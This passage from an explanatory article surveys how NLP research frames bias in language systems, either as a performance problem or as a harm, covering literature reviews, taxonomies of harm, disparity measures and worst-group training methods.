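# Bias in natural language processing research: as a performance problem and as a harm

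## What a biased language system is said to do wrong

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds software for human language, such as programs that translate, transcribe speech, sort comments into acceptable and abusive, or write text. A large literature examines "bias" in this software, usually meaning a difference in how a program handles women and men, Black and white people, or speakers of different dialects. Researchers mostly agree on the examples but much less on what is wrong with them. One common answer is that a biased system makes mistakes it could have avoided. Another is that it harms people, and that anyone who calls a system biased should explain who is harmed and why.

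Nearly all of these programs learn from examples. To build a program that detects abusive comments, a developer collects many thousands of comments that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The program will tend to rely on anything in the text that helps predict the label, whether or not it has anything to do with abuse. Some of these cues involve social groups. In a collection of 159,686 comments that Dixon and colleagues released in 2018, 9.6% are labelled "toxic". Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* that the share is 57.4% among the 868 comments containing the word "gay". This is presumably because people so often use the word as an insult. Classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on data skewed in this way flagged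 sentences like "She makes me happy to be gay" as abusive. A demographic correlation is a learned link of this kind between a social group, or language associated with it, and a system's output.

### Two sentences about the same behaviour

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in NLP and sorted the reasons those papers gave. They see normative reasoning, which concerns what is good, wrong or owed to people, in a statement by Zhang and colleagues that a text classifier should predict "with the semantic information rather than with the demographic group identity information" in a sentence. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, write that an excess of some gendered forms in the training data "leads to translations with identifiable errors", and that translations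 are better for sentences about men and for sentences with stereotypical roles. Blodgett and colleagues see this second statement as concerned only with how well the system works.

In the slides for a talk on the paper, Blodgett and colleagues simplify the pair further, to the claims that models should not rely on demographic attributes in a text and that models that do make more errors. In this version, the behaviour is the same and only the objection to it changes. On the performance-based framing, bias is a problem because it causes errors, poor generalisation to new text or unequal accuracy. On the harm-based framing, bias is a problem because of what it does to people, and the researcher has to state and justify what that is.

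The papers these sentences come from don't fit purely into one framing or the other. Zhang and colleagues also warn that misjudged comments may hinder minorities who want to express themselves online, which is a claim about harm, and Saunders and Byrne mention "harmful stereotypes" in their opening paragraph. The sentence about classifiers states a rule without naming a victim. A person could accept that rule because breaking it hurts people, because judging a comment by the group it mentions is wrong whoever gets hurt, or because the task is about the comment's meaning, which is close to a performance reason. The sentence is therefore normative, but it is a weaker example of the harm-based framing than its place in the pair suggests.

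Researchers who treat bias as a performance problem and those who treat it as a harm often measure the same things. Blodgett and colleagues classified Saunders and Byrne's stated reason only under "questionable correlations", but they classified the paper's techniques under stereotyping and unequal performance as well. Their case study covers African-American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken mainly by Black people in the United States. Four of the papers they discuss there report that grammatical taggers, parsers and language identifiers work less well on text with features of AAE. Two others report a comparable gap for toxicity detectors, which score tweets with those features as more offensive. All six papers compare a system's behaviour on two kinds of text, but only the two on toxicity discuss how the difference might affect people. They suggest that the scores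 may contribute to a low opinion of AAE, that platforms may remove more of its speakers' posts, and that speakers may have to change how they write.

### Accuracy, gaps and harm

People who call a language system biased can mean at least three things: that a demographic correlation lowers its overall accuracy, that it works less well for one group than for another, or that its behaviour harms people. A system can have one of these problems without the others more easily than one might expect.

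A crude rule that looks only at the word "gay" and calls all 868 comments containing it toxic would be right about 498 times and wrong about 370 times. Calling them all harmless would reverse those numbers. Relying on the word therefore improves overall accuracy on this collection, but it also flags some 370 harmless comments because they contain a word for gay people. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would see no problem, at least until the system is used on comments from elsewhere, where the word may be a less reliable sign of toxicity.

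The reverse can happen too: a system may show no gap between groups and still be useless. Zhang and colleagues use a measure that takes, for each identity word, the share of harmless test sentences that the model wrongly calls toxic, and adds up how far each share lies from the overall one:

FPED = Σ_z | FPR_z − FPR_overall |

FPR is the false positive rate, and z ranges over the identity words. As they note, a model that gives the same answer to every input gets a perfect score of zero.

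Saunders and Byrne face a related problem. They test translation on WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences in which the system must give a person the right grammatical gender in another language. One score is the difference between accuracy on stereotypical cases, such as male doctors and female nurses, and accuracy on the opposite cases. A system that translates nearly everyone as male gets about half of each set right, so this difference is close to zero. Saunders and Byrne therefore also report the ratio of male to female predictions, which should be close to one because WinoMT has about as many men as women. They mainly aim to improve overall accuracy, the share of people given the right gender.

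If *she* refers to the doctor in "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy", a correct German translation uses *die Ärztin*. A system trained on text in which most doctors are men may write *der Arzt*. An accuracy score counts this as one error, and if such errors happen more often to women than to men, there is a performance gap. To call the error a harm, someone has to make a further claim, perhaps that it misdescribes the doctor, that readers of many such translations come to see medicine as men's work, or that the person who sent the text now has to correct it. The accuracy score does not distinguish between these injuries, although they differ in kind and affect different people.

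### The kinds of harm

The vocabulary NLP researchers use for this step dates from 2017. That year, Kate Crawford, Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented a conference paper whose subtitle contrasted "allocative" with "representational" harms, and Crawford used the same distinction in a keynote at Neural Information Processing Systems, a leading machine learning conference. Other fields of machine learning adopted it quickly. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), for instance, uses it to define a system's "negative consequences".

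An allocational, or allocative, harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as jobs or credit, between social groups. Crawford gave the example of a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women, according to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*. The standard example in NLP is a program that filters résumés.

A language system causes a representational harm when it portrays a social group unfavourably, demeans it or fails to recognise it. Crawford stressed that this can happen "regardless of whether resources are being withheld". She cited Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. Sweeney argued that an employer who looks up an applicant and sees such an advertisement may turn the applicant down, which would also be an allocational harm. Crawford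 replied, in effect, that associating Black people with crime is already a harm before any employer looks. Identifying this harm does not require showing that the advertisement was a wrong answer to the search.

Failure to recognise a group is harder to establish, because the evidence is something missing from the output. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, propose that a claim of erasure needs a comparison with an alternative output that would do less to reproduce an undesirable social or historical pattern. It also needs a view of what the output should have contained. Leaving people's nationalities out of a summary is not erasure if the original document never mentioned them. Both requirements call for judgement, and a researcher cannot meet either by examining the output alone.

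Unequal performance fits both framings, and researchers have classified it in different ways. In 2020 Blodgett and colleagues counted it as a representational harm, in a residual group with denigrating language, because most papers outside the study of stereotypes were too unclear to sort further. Later researchers named it quality-of-service harm, meaning harm to people for whom a system works less well than for others. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) lists it beside stereotyping and erasure. In *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 works and made it one of five main categories. They found strong agreement in the literature on its definition, as on those of allocative and representational harm. Their example is speech recognition with a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.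 The harms they list from such a difference are frustration, a sense of exclusion, the extra work of altering one's speech, and the loss of the product's benefits.

Definitions of harm differ in how much argument they require beyond evidence of a performance gap. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for measuring unfairness, says that quality-of-service harm can occur when a system works less well for one person than for another, even if it withholds nothing. Under that definition, measuring the gap provides most of the evidence of harm. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, describe a technology that performs better for some groups, "leading to an unjust distribution of benefits". They may mean that any such gap is unjust, but a sceptic can reasonably ask why.

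The categories also overlap. A 2019 paper by Davidson and colleagues found that detectors of abusive language penalise AAE. Blodgett and colleagues classed the paper's motivation as representational, but five years later Talat and Blodgett used it to illustrate allocative harm, because a platform that penalises these posts may shut their writers out of full participation. Both descriptions seem right. In *Situated Data, Situated Systems*, Havens, Terras and colleagues (2020) link the harms causally, arguing that representational harm may cause unequal performance, which leads to allocative harm.

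### Text about a group and text by its members

The AAE papers deal with text that members of a group write, while the comments containing "gay" mention a group, whoever wrote them. Researchers have used the phrase "racial bias" for problems with both kinds of text, and Blodgett and colleagues object that this hides an important difference. When a classifier misreads text by a group's members, its errors affect those members, as when a platform deletes their posts or a search engine passes over their pages. When it misreads text about a group, anyone may have written the text, and the people wronged may include those it describes.

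It is easy to slip between bias against the people who produce a text and bias against the people it mentions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 sentiment analysis systems, programs that estimate how positive or negative a text is. They motivated the work partly with the danger that a system might rate utterances from one race or gender as less positive, and with the example of a customer support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's. But they measured how scores changed between sentences that differ only in the race or gender of a person mentioned. A system could pass that test and still misjudge what Black customers write, since swapping a name in a template doesn't test how the system handles dialect.

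### What "bias" means

Some of the confusion comes from the word "bias" itself. In statistics, an estimator's bias is the difference between its average result over many samples and the true value, E[θ̂] − θ, and a sample is biased if it over- or under-represents part of a population. Neither use implies blame, and even a thermometer that always reads two degrees high is biased in the statistical sense.

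Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave "bias" a moral sense for computing in 1996, and Havens and colleagues adopt it for NLP, in which biased systems "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". The discrimination must be both systematic and unfair. A fault that affects users at random is not systematic, and a spam filter discriminates systematically against spammers without being unfair to them. This moral sense differs from the statistical one. A model that reproduces exactly the proportion of men among doctors has no statistical bias as an estimate of that proportion, but whether it discriminates unfairly depends on how someone uses it. Talat and Blodgett call bias an "essentially contested" construct, one with several and sometimes conflicting meanings. Fairlearn's developers avoid the word when they describe what their software does, and define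 unfairness by its impact on people, whatever the cause.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two senses of bias. They treat the skew in their comment data as selection bias, an ordinary statistical defect in which some cases are more likely than others to enter a sample. But they imagine the sample as drawn from an ideal world without discrimination, rather than from the actual comments on the internet. In that world, whether a comment mentions a group is unrelated to whether it is toxic. Their bias is therefore an error of estimation, measured against a true value that is set by a moral judgement.

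## What papers on bias give as their reasons

Zhang and colleagues state the standard to which they hold their data, but many authors don't. Since 2020, three teams have read papers on bias to count how many authors say what they mean by the word or why bias matters. Their headline figures are similar, but the teams counted different things in different sets of papers.

### The 146 papers of 2020

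Blodgett and colleagues tried to read every paper on bias in NLP. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP research, for papers available before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness", then followed citations to and from those papers to find any that used other words. They kept only work on social bias in systems for written text, which left out speech recognition. They also dropped studies that use language software to measure prejudice in texts or in society, rather than to criticise the software itself. Of the remaining papers, 54 (more than a third) deal with word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which many language systems represent words.

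Blodgett and colleagues sorted each paper twice, once by the reasons its authors gave for the work and once by the technique they proposed for measuring or reducing bias.

| Category | Papers giving it as a reason | Papers with a technique for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
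| Only a vague reason, or none | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and general frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The columns add up to more than 146 because many papers appear in several rows.

"Questionable correlations" are correlations between a system's behaviour and "features of language that are typically associated with particular social groups". An example would be a toxicity score that rises when a comment contains the word "gay" or features of AAE. The definition doesn't specify an injury or what makes a correlation questionable. The same category would therefore include the objection that the correlation produces wrong predictions and the objection that nobody should be judged by it even when the prediction is right.

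According to Blodgett and colleagues, 32% of the papers "are not motivated by any apparent normative concerns" and often focus on system performance instead. They give the example of Saunders and Byrne's remark about translations with identifiable errors. The 32% is the nearest thing to an estimate of how common the performance-based framing was in 2020, but it is rough. The 47 papers under questionable correlations are also 32% of 146, so the figure is probably just the size of that category. If so, it may be too high, because 33% of papers gave more than one reason and some of the 47 may also have mentioned a harm. It may also be too low, because an author who objected only to unequal accuracy would fall under "other representational harms" and be counted as concerned with harm.

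Another 16% of the papers gave only vague reasons or none. Vague reasons can still be moral. Blodgett and colleagues quote Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), who write that no NLP system should discriminate against a human "on the basis of demographic attributes", and May and colleagues (2019), who connect word embeddings with "scaling up social injustice". These reasons are vague because they leave out what it would mean for an NLP system to discriminate and how embeddings contribute to injustice. The two percentages together therefore don't show that nearly half of these papers had no moral concern behind them.

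### Reasons that do not match the techniques

Thirty papers, or 21%, give allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four propose a way to measure or reduce it. The large share of work on embeddings probably explains part of this gap. An embedding affects who gets a job only if someone builds it into a program for screening applicants, and the effect then depends on how the program uses it and what the employer does with the results. People who study embeddings therefore tend to describe a harm that might happen later. Zhou and colleagues (2019), for instance, want to reduce gender bias in embeddings to keep it "from affecting downstream applications".

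Blodgett and colleagues found that 16% of the papers named both an immediate representational harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant allocational one. The distant harm was usually an imagined effect of stereotypes on résumé filtering. Many authors used this distant harm to justify their choice of what to measure, even when they did not measure it.

A paper can reasonably measure bias without measuring its effects on people if other research has linked the two. A chemist can test paint for lead without following the children who live with it, because earlier researchers have tied lead to illness. An author who measures bias in an embedding and worries about hiring needs similar evidence that the bias affects hiring, either from their own experiments or from someone else's.

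Stereotyping shows the opposite pattern, with 58 papers offering a technique and only 50 giving it as a reason. Blodgett and colleagues note that some papers on embeddings state quite different motivations but still propose ways to measure stereotyping. One likely cause is that ready-made tests for stereotyping already existed. In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues published the Word Embedding Association Test, which adapts a well-known test from social psychology. For example, it compares how close names associated with African Americans and with European Americans are to pleasant and unpleasant words. Blodgett and colleagues found that techniques for other kinds of bias mostly lacked such grounding in research outside NLP.

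They also found that nearly all the authors looked for bias in a system's predictions, and many looked in its training data too, but few questioned the decisions made before that. Sap and colleagues (2019), an exception, told some of the people labelling tweets about possible dialect differences, and those people were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of AAE as offensive. This is a problem for treating bias as a matter of accuracy, because a system's accuracy is measured against such labels.

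### Fifty papers from 2022

Blodgett and colleagues urged authors to say which behaviours are harmful, to whom and why. In *Moving beyond harm*, Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025) examined papers published two years after that advice. They searched the titles and abstracts of the ACL Anthology's 2022 papers for ten words, including "bias", "stereotype", "fairness" and "equity", and found 646. Two readers read the abstracts and kept 207 that seemed to address discriminatory behaviour by a language system. The team then coded a random sample of 50 of these in detail.

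The language of harm was by far the most common in the 50 papers, though many authors also wrote about fairness. More than two thirds of the papers used ethical terms. In the rest, the authors called the behaviour merely undesirable, referred to legal violations, or measured bias without saying that it might be a problem. Only 22 of the 50 papers included any attempt to explain an ethical claim. Twenty-five papers cited non-technical work on the subject, including, in seven cases, Blodgett and colleagues' review.

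Schulz and colleagues required little of an explanation. They accepted the statement by Husse and Spitz (2022) that biases in language models "promote structural discrimination in downstream tasks", although Husse and Spitz never define bias or say what structural discrimination would look like in those tasks. They found no explanation in Akyürek and colleagues (2022), who present a test covering "16 harmful stereotypes" but don't explain what is wrong with stereotyping. An, Liu and Zhang (2022) write that biased embeddings would cause "allocational and representational harms" and cite Blodgett and colleagues, but they don't explain the claim either. Authors can evidently use the terms of the harm-based framing without giving the argument that is supposed to accompany them.

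The share of 22 in 50 may even be too high. Schulz and colleagues replaced 14 of the papers they first drew because, on a full reading, these didn't fit the topic. Most of the 14 mentioned the technology's effect on society in the abstract and never returned to it. Removing such papers makes sense for a study of research on discrimination, but it also leaves out some authors who raised a social concern without giving reasons for it. With only 50 papers, the true share among similar papers could also easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower.

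Schulz and colleagues also recorded what each paper gave as the cause of the problem and what it proposed to do about it. The usual explanation was that a system behaves badly because it is biased, and that it is biased because its training data are. In all but one of the papers, the main contribution was a technical remedy or a way of measuring bias. The exception was Søgaard's *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?* (2022), which is about regulating research and deployment. Schulz and colleagues think the narrow vocabulary is partly to blame, and would replace harm with injustice as the central concept.

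Schulz and colleagues' choice of archive may exaggerate the pattern. The ACL Anthology doesn't include the conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, and researchers who want to write about society rather than software may well send their papers to those conferences instead. Schulz and colleagues concede this, but reply that NLP should include such work even if engineers can't do it alone.

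### What counts as a definition

Ghosh and Wilson (2025) report the largest of the three figures in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, where 155 of 189 papers (82%) gave no working definition of bias. They collected papers from 2014 onwards from the ACL Anthology and three venues that cover AI more widely, so the collection includes some work on image generators.

The 82% needs some unpacking. In 61 of the 155 papers, the authors gave an example of bias in place of a definition. In the other 94 they defined or evaluated it purely mathematically. Ranaldi and colleagues (2024), for instance, start from a stereotype score *ss*, which runs from 0 to 100 according to how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, and convert it into

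nss = min(ss, 100 − ss) / 0.5

A model with no preference has *ss* = 50 and gets the perfect score of 100. A model that always prefers the stereotype, or always prefers the reverse, gets 0. Most people would call this a precise definition, but it comes with no reason for thinking that an even split is the right target, or that a model which always reverses stereotypes is as bad as one which always repeats them. Ghosh and Wilson's complaint is really that papers of this sort define bias only as a number.

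Some of the 34 papers that passed their test don't give such a reason either. One of their examples of a clear definition comes from Chen and colleagues (2024), who study people and language models as judges of text and distinguish biases that depend on a text's meaning from biases that don't. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't identify who is harmed.

For *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, Bhandari (2025) read 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias, mostly the tendency of language models to favour Western culture. He judged that 75% defined bias concretely, a much higher share than Ghosh and Wilson found. This percentage is weak evidence about the field because he picked the papers by hand for a small university course project. But he also accepted definitions of a kind that Ghosh and Wilson did not. Counting their 94 mathematical papers as having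 a definition would raise their figure from 18% to as much as 68%, so this coding decision could account for most of the difference between the two results.

Ghosh and Wilson's sample is also narrow, though it spans ten years. They required a paper's title or abstract to contain both a term such as "AI" or "large language model" and a term such as "bias", "harm" or "stereotype". That gave them 208 papers from the ACL Anthology before manual screening. Schulz and colleagues found 207 papers that looked relevant in the same archive for 2022 alone. Ghosh and Wilson must have missed most of the NLP literature on bias, especially older work by people who would have called their systems classifiers or parsers rather than AI.

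Of the 189 papers, 151 cover gender. The most common reason given is that large datasets with gender labels already exist. That may be a sensible reason to use gender as an example, but it is unrelated to which group suffers most.

### Comparing the reviews

A paper can give a moral reason without defining bias, as Kaneko and Bollegala's quoted statement suggests, or give a formula without any reason. Two of the reviews criticize Saunders and Byrne's paper on translation, on different grounds. Blodgett and colleagues cite it as an example of a paper that lacks a normative reason. Ghosh and Wilson list it among those without a definition because it illustrates bias with the sentence about the doctor and the nurse. Neither criticism means that Saunders and Byrne are indifferent to harm.

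| Review | Papers read | Published | What the readers looked for | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blodgett and colleagues | 146, on NLP | Before May 2020 | A normative reason for the work | 32% had none; a further 16% had vague reasons or none |
| Schulz and colleagues | 50, on NLP | 2022 | An explanation of any ethical claim | 44% had one |
| Ghosh and Wilson | 189, on AI and language models | From 2014 | A definition of bias in words | 18% had one |
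| Bhandari | 20, on cultural bias | 2025 | A concrete definition; a clear normative reason | 75% had a definition; 45% had a reason |

None of these reviewers reports how often two readers coded the same paper the same way, which matters because the judgements are hard. Bhandari's example of clear normative reasoning is a sentence in which Nimo and colleagues (2025) observe that medical language models keep defaulting to Western treatments, and that this suggests biases remain in their training. Another reader could fairly call that a finding rather than a reason.

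### Whether anything has changed since 2020

Ghosh and Wilson believe that researchers have not followed Blodgett and colleagues' advice. Their main evidence is the number of recent papers without a definition, which they give as 94 of 155 papers in the abstract and 74 of 136 in the introduction. The body of the paper has no count by year to show which is correct. It gives 94 as the number of papers with a purely mathematical treatment of bias, so the abstract may repeat the wrong figure. The version published in conference proceedings has the same discrepancy. Even a correct count would not show a trend without the total number of recent papers in the sample, because the literature has grown so much that most papers of any kind are recent.

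Their other evidence is better. They found only three papers whose authors explicitly referred to Blodgett and colleagues' advice when defining bias, although that review had more than 1,400 citations by then. Researchers in their sample mostly cited it for its definitions of allocational and representational harm. Schulz and colleagues' sample suggests the same, most clearly in the paper by An, Liu and Zhang.

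The 2020 and 2022 figures are not directly comparable, and whether they suggest progress depends on which ones are used. Blodgett and colleagues found that roughly half of the earlier papers gave either no normative reason or only a vague one. In 2022, more than two thirds of papers contained ethical terms, which would suggest progress, but only 44% contained an explanation, which would not. Using a moral word is easier than giving a clear moral reason, and Blodgett and colleagues' category lies somewhere between the two. Measuring change would require applying one set of rules to papers from both periods, which none of these reviewers did.

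In their review *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together, on the abstracts of 6,520 AI papers published since 2000. They identified 18 topics and two broad conceptions of bias. In the technical conception, bias is a persistent departure from accuracy, while in the sociotechnical one it is a departure from equality or fairness between social groups. This division, found across AI research, resembles the one between bias as a performance problem and bias as a harm.

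Jarrahi and colleagues' search covered every use of the word "bias", including the adjustable numbers called biases in neural networks and a kind of distortion in MRI scans. In the topic on NLP, they found that researchers mostly understand bias as a product of training data that reflect social inequality, and often stress its harms. Their representative paper for that topic is a study of gender stereotypes in online fiction, the sort of work Blodgett and colleagues left out. Jarrahi and colleagues don't compare earlier with later papers on NLP, and their method, based on word counts, could hardly show whether an author explains a harm or only mentions it.

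Papers from 2026 show that at least some researchers have taken up the criticism. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents discriminate when they act on someone's behalf. It examines what agents do rather than what they say, and cites Blodgett and colleagues' call to focus on actual harms as the reason. This is an attempt to measure allocational harm, for which only four of the 146 papers had a technique. Liu and colleagues, who include Blodgett, say the field still has no clear and cohesive basis for identifying erasure, six years after she and her co-authors listed failure to recognise a group among the representational harms.

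The reviews since 2020 give no new figure for the share of papers that justify their work on performance grounds. Schulz and colleagues had a category for behaviour that authors called negative but not ethically wrong, but it also included legal violations and unsafe systems. Ghosh and Wilson looked for definitions rather than motives. Some papers still treat bias as a performance problem. Bhandari reports that at least three of the 20 papers from 2025 that he reviewed define cultural bias as a model's poorer performance on non-Western material. In one of the three, on the understanding of metaphors, he found no description of harm to users beyond the model's inaccuracy.

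## The case for treating bias as a performance problem

A language model that misreads metaphors from outside the West has failed at the task its developers set it. Developers can recognize this failure and want to fix it without a theory of cultural injustice. This is much of the appeal of the performance-based framing, which treats bias as one of the faults that engineers already know how to measure and have their own reasons to fix.

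Programs trained on newspaper text have long worked badly on social media posts, because they rely on words and senses that are common in newspapers and rarer elsewhere. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, argue that the same problem arises when a program is trained mostly on one kind of speaker, because people of other ages, regions and backgrounds use language differently. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, give the example of "That was a sick performance!", which expresses praise from a teenager and disgust from an octogenarian. They view a bias as a prior expectation that is neither good nor bad in itself. It becomes a problem when a system keeps it despite contrary evidence, or when someone uses the system where the expectation doesn't hold.

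Researchers can also usually measure such failures against a gold standard, meaning a set of test answers that they treat as correct. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, searched the 146 papers from Blodgett and colleagues' review for measures that compare a system's performance across groups on a practical task. They found 26, and could write 22 of them in one of three general forms. The simplest compares groups in pairs:

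(1/N) Σ d(φ(S_i), φ(S_j))

S_i is the set of test items for group i, φ is a score such as accuracy, d is usually the difference between two scores, and N is typically the number of pairs. In the other two forms, researchers compare each group with a background such as the whole test set, or compare all the groups at once. Going by the formulas Czarnowska and colleagues list, all but four of the 22 measures need gold labels. This shows that people who measure bias by differences in performance are mostly doing the same thing under different names, but not that most bias is of that kind, since Czarnowska and colleagues were looking for such differences.

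### Outcome disparity and error disparity

Shah and colleagues offer the most complete version of this approach. They take their starting point from educational testing, where Swinton wrote in 1981 that a test has predictive bias if it gives systematically different predictions for subgroups "who are in fact identical on that specific criterion". Let Y be the true value of some outcome, Ŷ the system's prediction, and A a human attribute such as age or gender. P is the ideal distribution, the one the system ought to produce, and Q is the distribution it does produce. An outcome disparity exists when the two differ (≁):

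Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ P(Y | A)

An error disparity exists when the size of the error, ε = |Y − Ŷ|, is distributed differently for people with different values of the attribute:

Q(ε | A_i) ≁ Q(ε | A_j)

Either one is enough for predictive bias. Both depend on the application, so the same program can be biased when a developer uses it for one population and unbiased for another.

It is easy to have one disparity without the other. Take 100 pictures of people in kitchens, 58 of women and 42 of men, and suppose that the ideal is simply to describe the pictures correctly. A captioning program that calls ten of the women men and ten of the men women still reports 58 women, so it has no outcome disparity, but it errs on 17% of the women and 24% of the men. A program that errs on exactly a fifth of each group has no error disparity, but it reports about 55 women. In general, if a share p of the people are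 women and the program errs at the same rate e for both groups, it will report a share of

p + e(1 − 2p)

This equals p only if the program makes no errors or the groups are the same size. In every other case, the program shows at least one of the disparities. Shah and colleagues say something similar about every model that makes errors, and they call bias "nearly inevitable" in statistical models. An engineer who accepts their definition needs to set a tolerance for bias, because a model will rarely have none.

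### Four origins

Shah and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly treated the symptoms of bias, and that bias tends to return if nobody finds its origin. They name four origins. In the formulas below, s marks the source data used to train the system, and t marks the target population the system is meant for.

Label bias arises when the training labels themselves depart from the ideal:

Q(Y_s | A_s) ≁ P(Y_s | A_s)

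Sap and colleagues, for example, studied people who mark harmless tweets by Black writers as offensive because they don't know the writers' norms.

Selection bias arises when the people behind the training data differ from the people the system will serve:

Q(A_s) ≁ P(A_t)

The standard example is the "Wall Street Journal effect", which Hovy and Søgaard first documented in 2015. Developers have long trained part-of-speech taggers, programs that mark words as nouns, verbs and so on, on articles from that newspaper. Its writers were mostly educated, middle-aged white men working in the 1980s and 1990s, and the taggers make more mistakes on text by people under 35 and by ethnic minorities. This is probably the best example for the performance-based framing, because it can happen without anyone being prejudiced, the cause is clear, and a wider sample of writers is an obvious remedy. Hovy and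 Prabhumoye add that the problem will get worse by itself, since young people make up a large part of the world's population and language keeps changing from that of the old articles.

Overamplification can occur even if the labels and the sample are both fine. The model learns a real difference between groups and exaggerates it:

Q(Ŷ_s | A_s) ≁ Q(Y_s | A_s)

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a set of images in which 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mention women, while models trained on it predict women 63% of the time. They credit the second figure to *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), but neither figure is in that paper. Its example is cooking, where women were the cooks in 67% of the training images and in 84% of the trained model's predictions. That increase is much larger than the average amplification, which was 5 percentage points for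 verbs and 3.6 points for objects. Slightly fewer than half of the verbs showed any amplification.

If new images resemble the training images, as Zhao and colleagues assume, then in every 100 pictures of cooking the model must mislabel at least 17 men as women. Those are errors regardless of who one thinks ought to cook. To reduce the bias, Zhao and colleagues adjust the model's predictions until the gender ratio for each verb is close to the ratio in the training data. On the verb test set, this cut the average amplification from 4.2 points to 2.5, while accuracy fell from 24.14% to 24.01%.

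They reasonably present this as a correction that loses almost no accuracy. But it gained none either, so an engineer who cared only about accuracy would have had no reason to make it. The procedure also aims for 67% women among the cooks, so even if it worked perfectly, the model would still associate women with cooking as strongly as the training images do.

The fourth origin, semantic bias, lies in the word embeddings a system uses. Texts mention male doctors more often than female ones, and embeddings learned from those texts associate "doctor" more closely with "he" than with "she", although a system with such associations can still be equally accurate across groups. Shah and colleagues count embeddings as a separate origin partly because developers often download them pretrained, without the text they were learned from.

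The scheme can help someone repair a faulty system, but the origins are harder to separate in practice. Shah and colleagues note that label bias and selection bias often interact. They also describe early attempts to tell post-traumatic stress from depression in social media posts, where the models had mostly learned the users' age and gender. Hovy and Prabhumoye later added a fifth source, research design, by which they mostly mean the field's concentration on English. A random sample of tweets from 2013 contained 31 languages, and about two thirds of those languages had no collection of parsed sentences for training a parser. This gap can't be measured as an error disparity, because nobody has built a system whose errors could be counted.

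### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Engineers have an ordinary motive to fix bias if fairer systems are also more accurate overall. The evidence is mixed. Shah and colleagues cite several studies in which classifiers improved when they took account of a writer's demographics, and one by Li and colleagues (2018) in which training a model to ignore demographic signals improved performance across groups. But *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?* (2022) reports that such gains can be misleading. Adapting language models to demographic groups raised their scores in four languages, as earlier work would predict. After controlling for the text's topic and the model's proficiency in the language, the researchers concluded that the gains didn't come from demographic knowledge.

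There is a more basic difficulty. In standard training, the developer adjusts a model to make its average error as small as possible, and a small group adds little to an average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a different goal, which is to minimise the error of whichever group has the most:

minimise over θ: max_g E_g[ℓ(θ)]

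Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, ℓ for its loss (a measure of how wrong it is on an example), and E_g for the average over group g. This is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

Sagawa and colleagues' language task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, contradictions often contain words like "never" and "nobody", because the paid writers found negation an easy way to contradict a sentence. A model can do well on average by treating these words as a sign of contradiction, but it then fails on sentence pairs that contain a negation and agree. Sagawa and colleagues split the data into six groups by label and by the presence of a negation. The smallest group had only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Standard training gave 82.8% accuracy on average and 66.0% on the worst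 group. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group to 77.7%, while the average fell to 81.4%.

This worked only when they stopped training early. A large network can eventually fit almost every training example, including those in the smallest group. Even the worst group's training error is then close to zero, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. Without early stopping, it reached only 66.4% accuracy on the worst group.

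Sagawa and colleagues used the same method on photographs of celebrities, where a model that classifies hair colour tends to misjudge blond men because few of the photographs show them. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% under standard training to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy from 94.8% to 91.8%. The mathematics is identical for negation words and for gender, which supports the claim that a demographic correlation can be an ordinary spurious correlation that requires no separate theory.

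The method does need someone to choose the groups in advance and label the training data with them. Shah and colleagues worry about this too and suggest that an attribute nobody now thinks about, such as handedness, might one day turn out to matter.

The CivilComments task in *WILDS* (2020), a set of tests for models that face data unlike their training data, applies worst-group accuracy to toxicity detection. It has 450,000 comments on online articles, labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Dividing each identity's comments into toxic and harmless gives 16 overlapping groups, and a model's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. A classifier that treats "gay" as a sign of abuse will get a low score, even if its average accuracy is high. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*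 (2021) compares several training methods on this task and finds that standard training had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy.

A small invented case shows what is at stake in choosing between the two scores.

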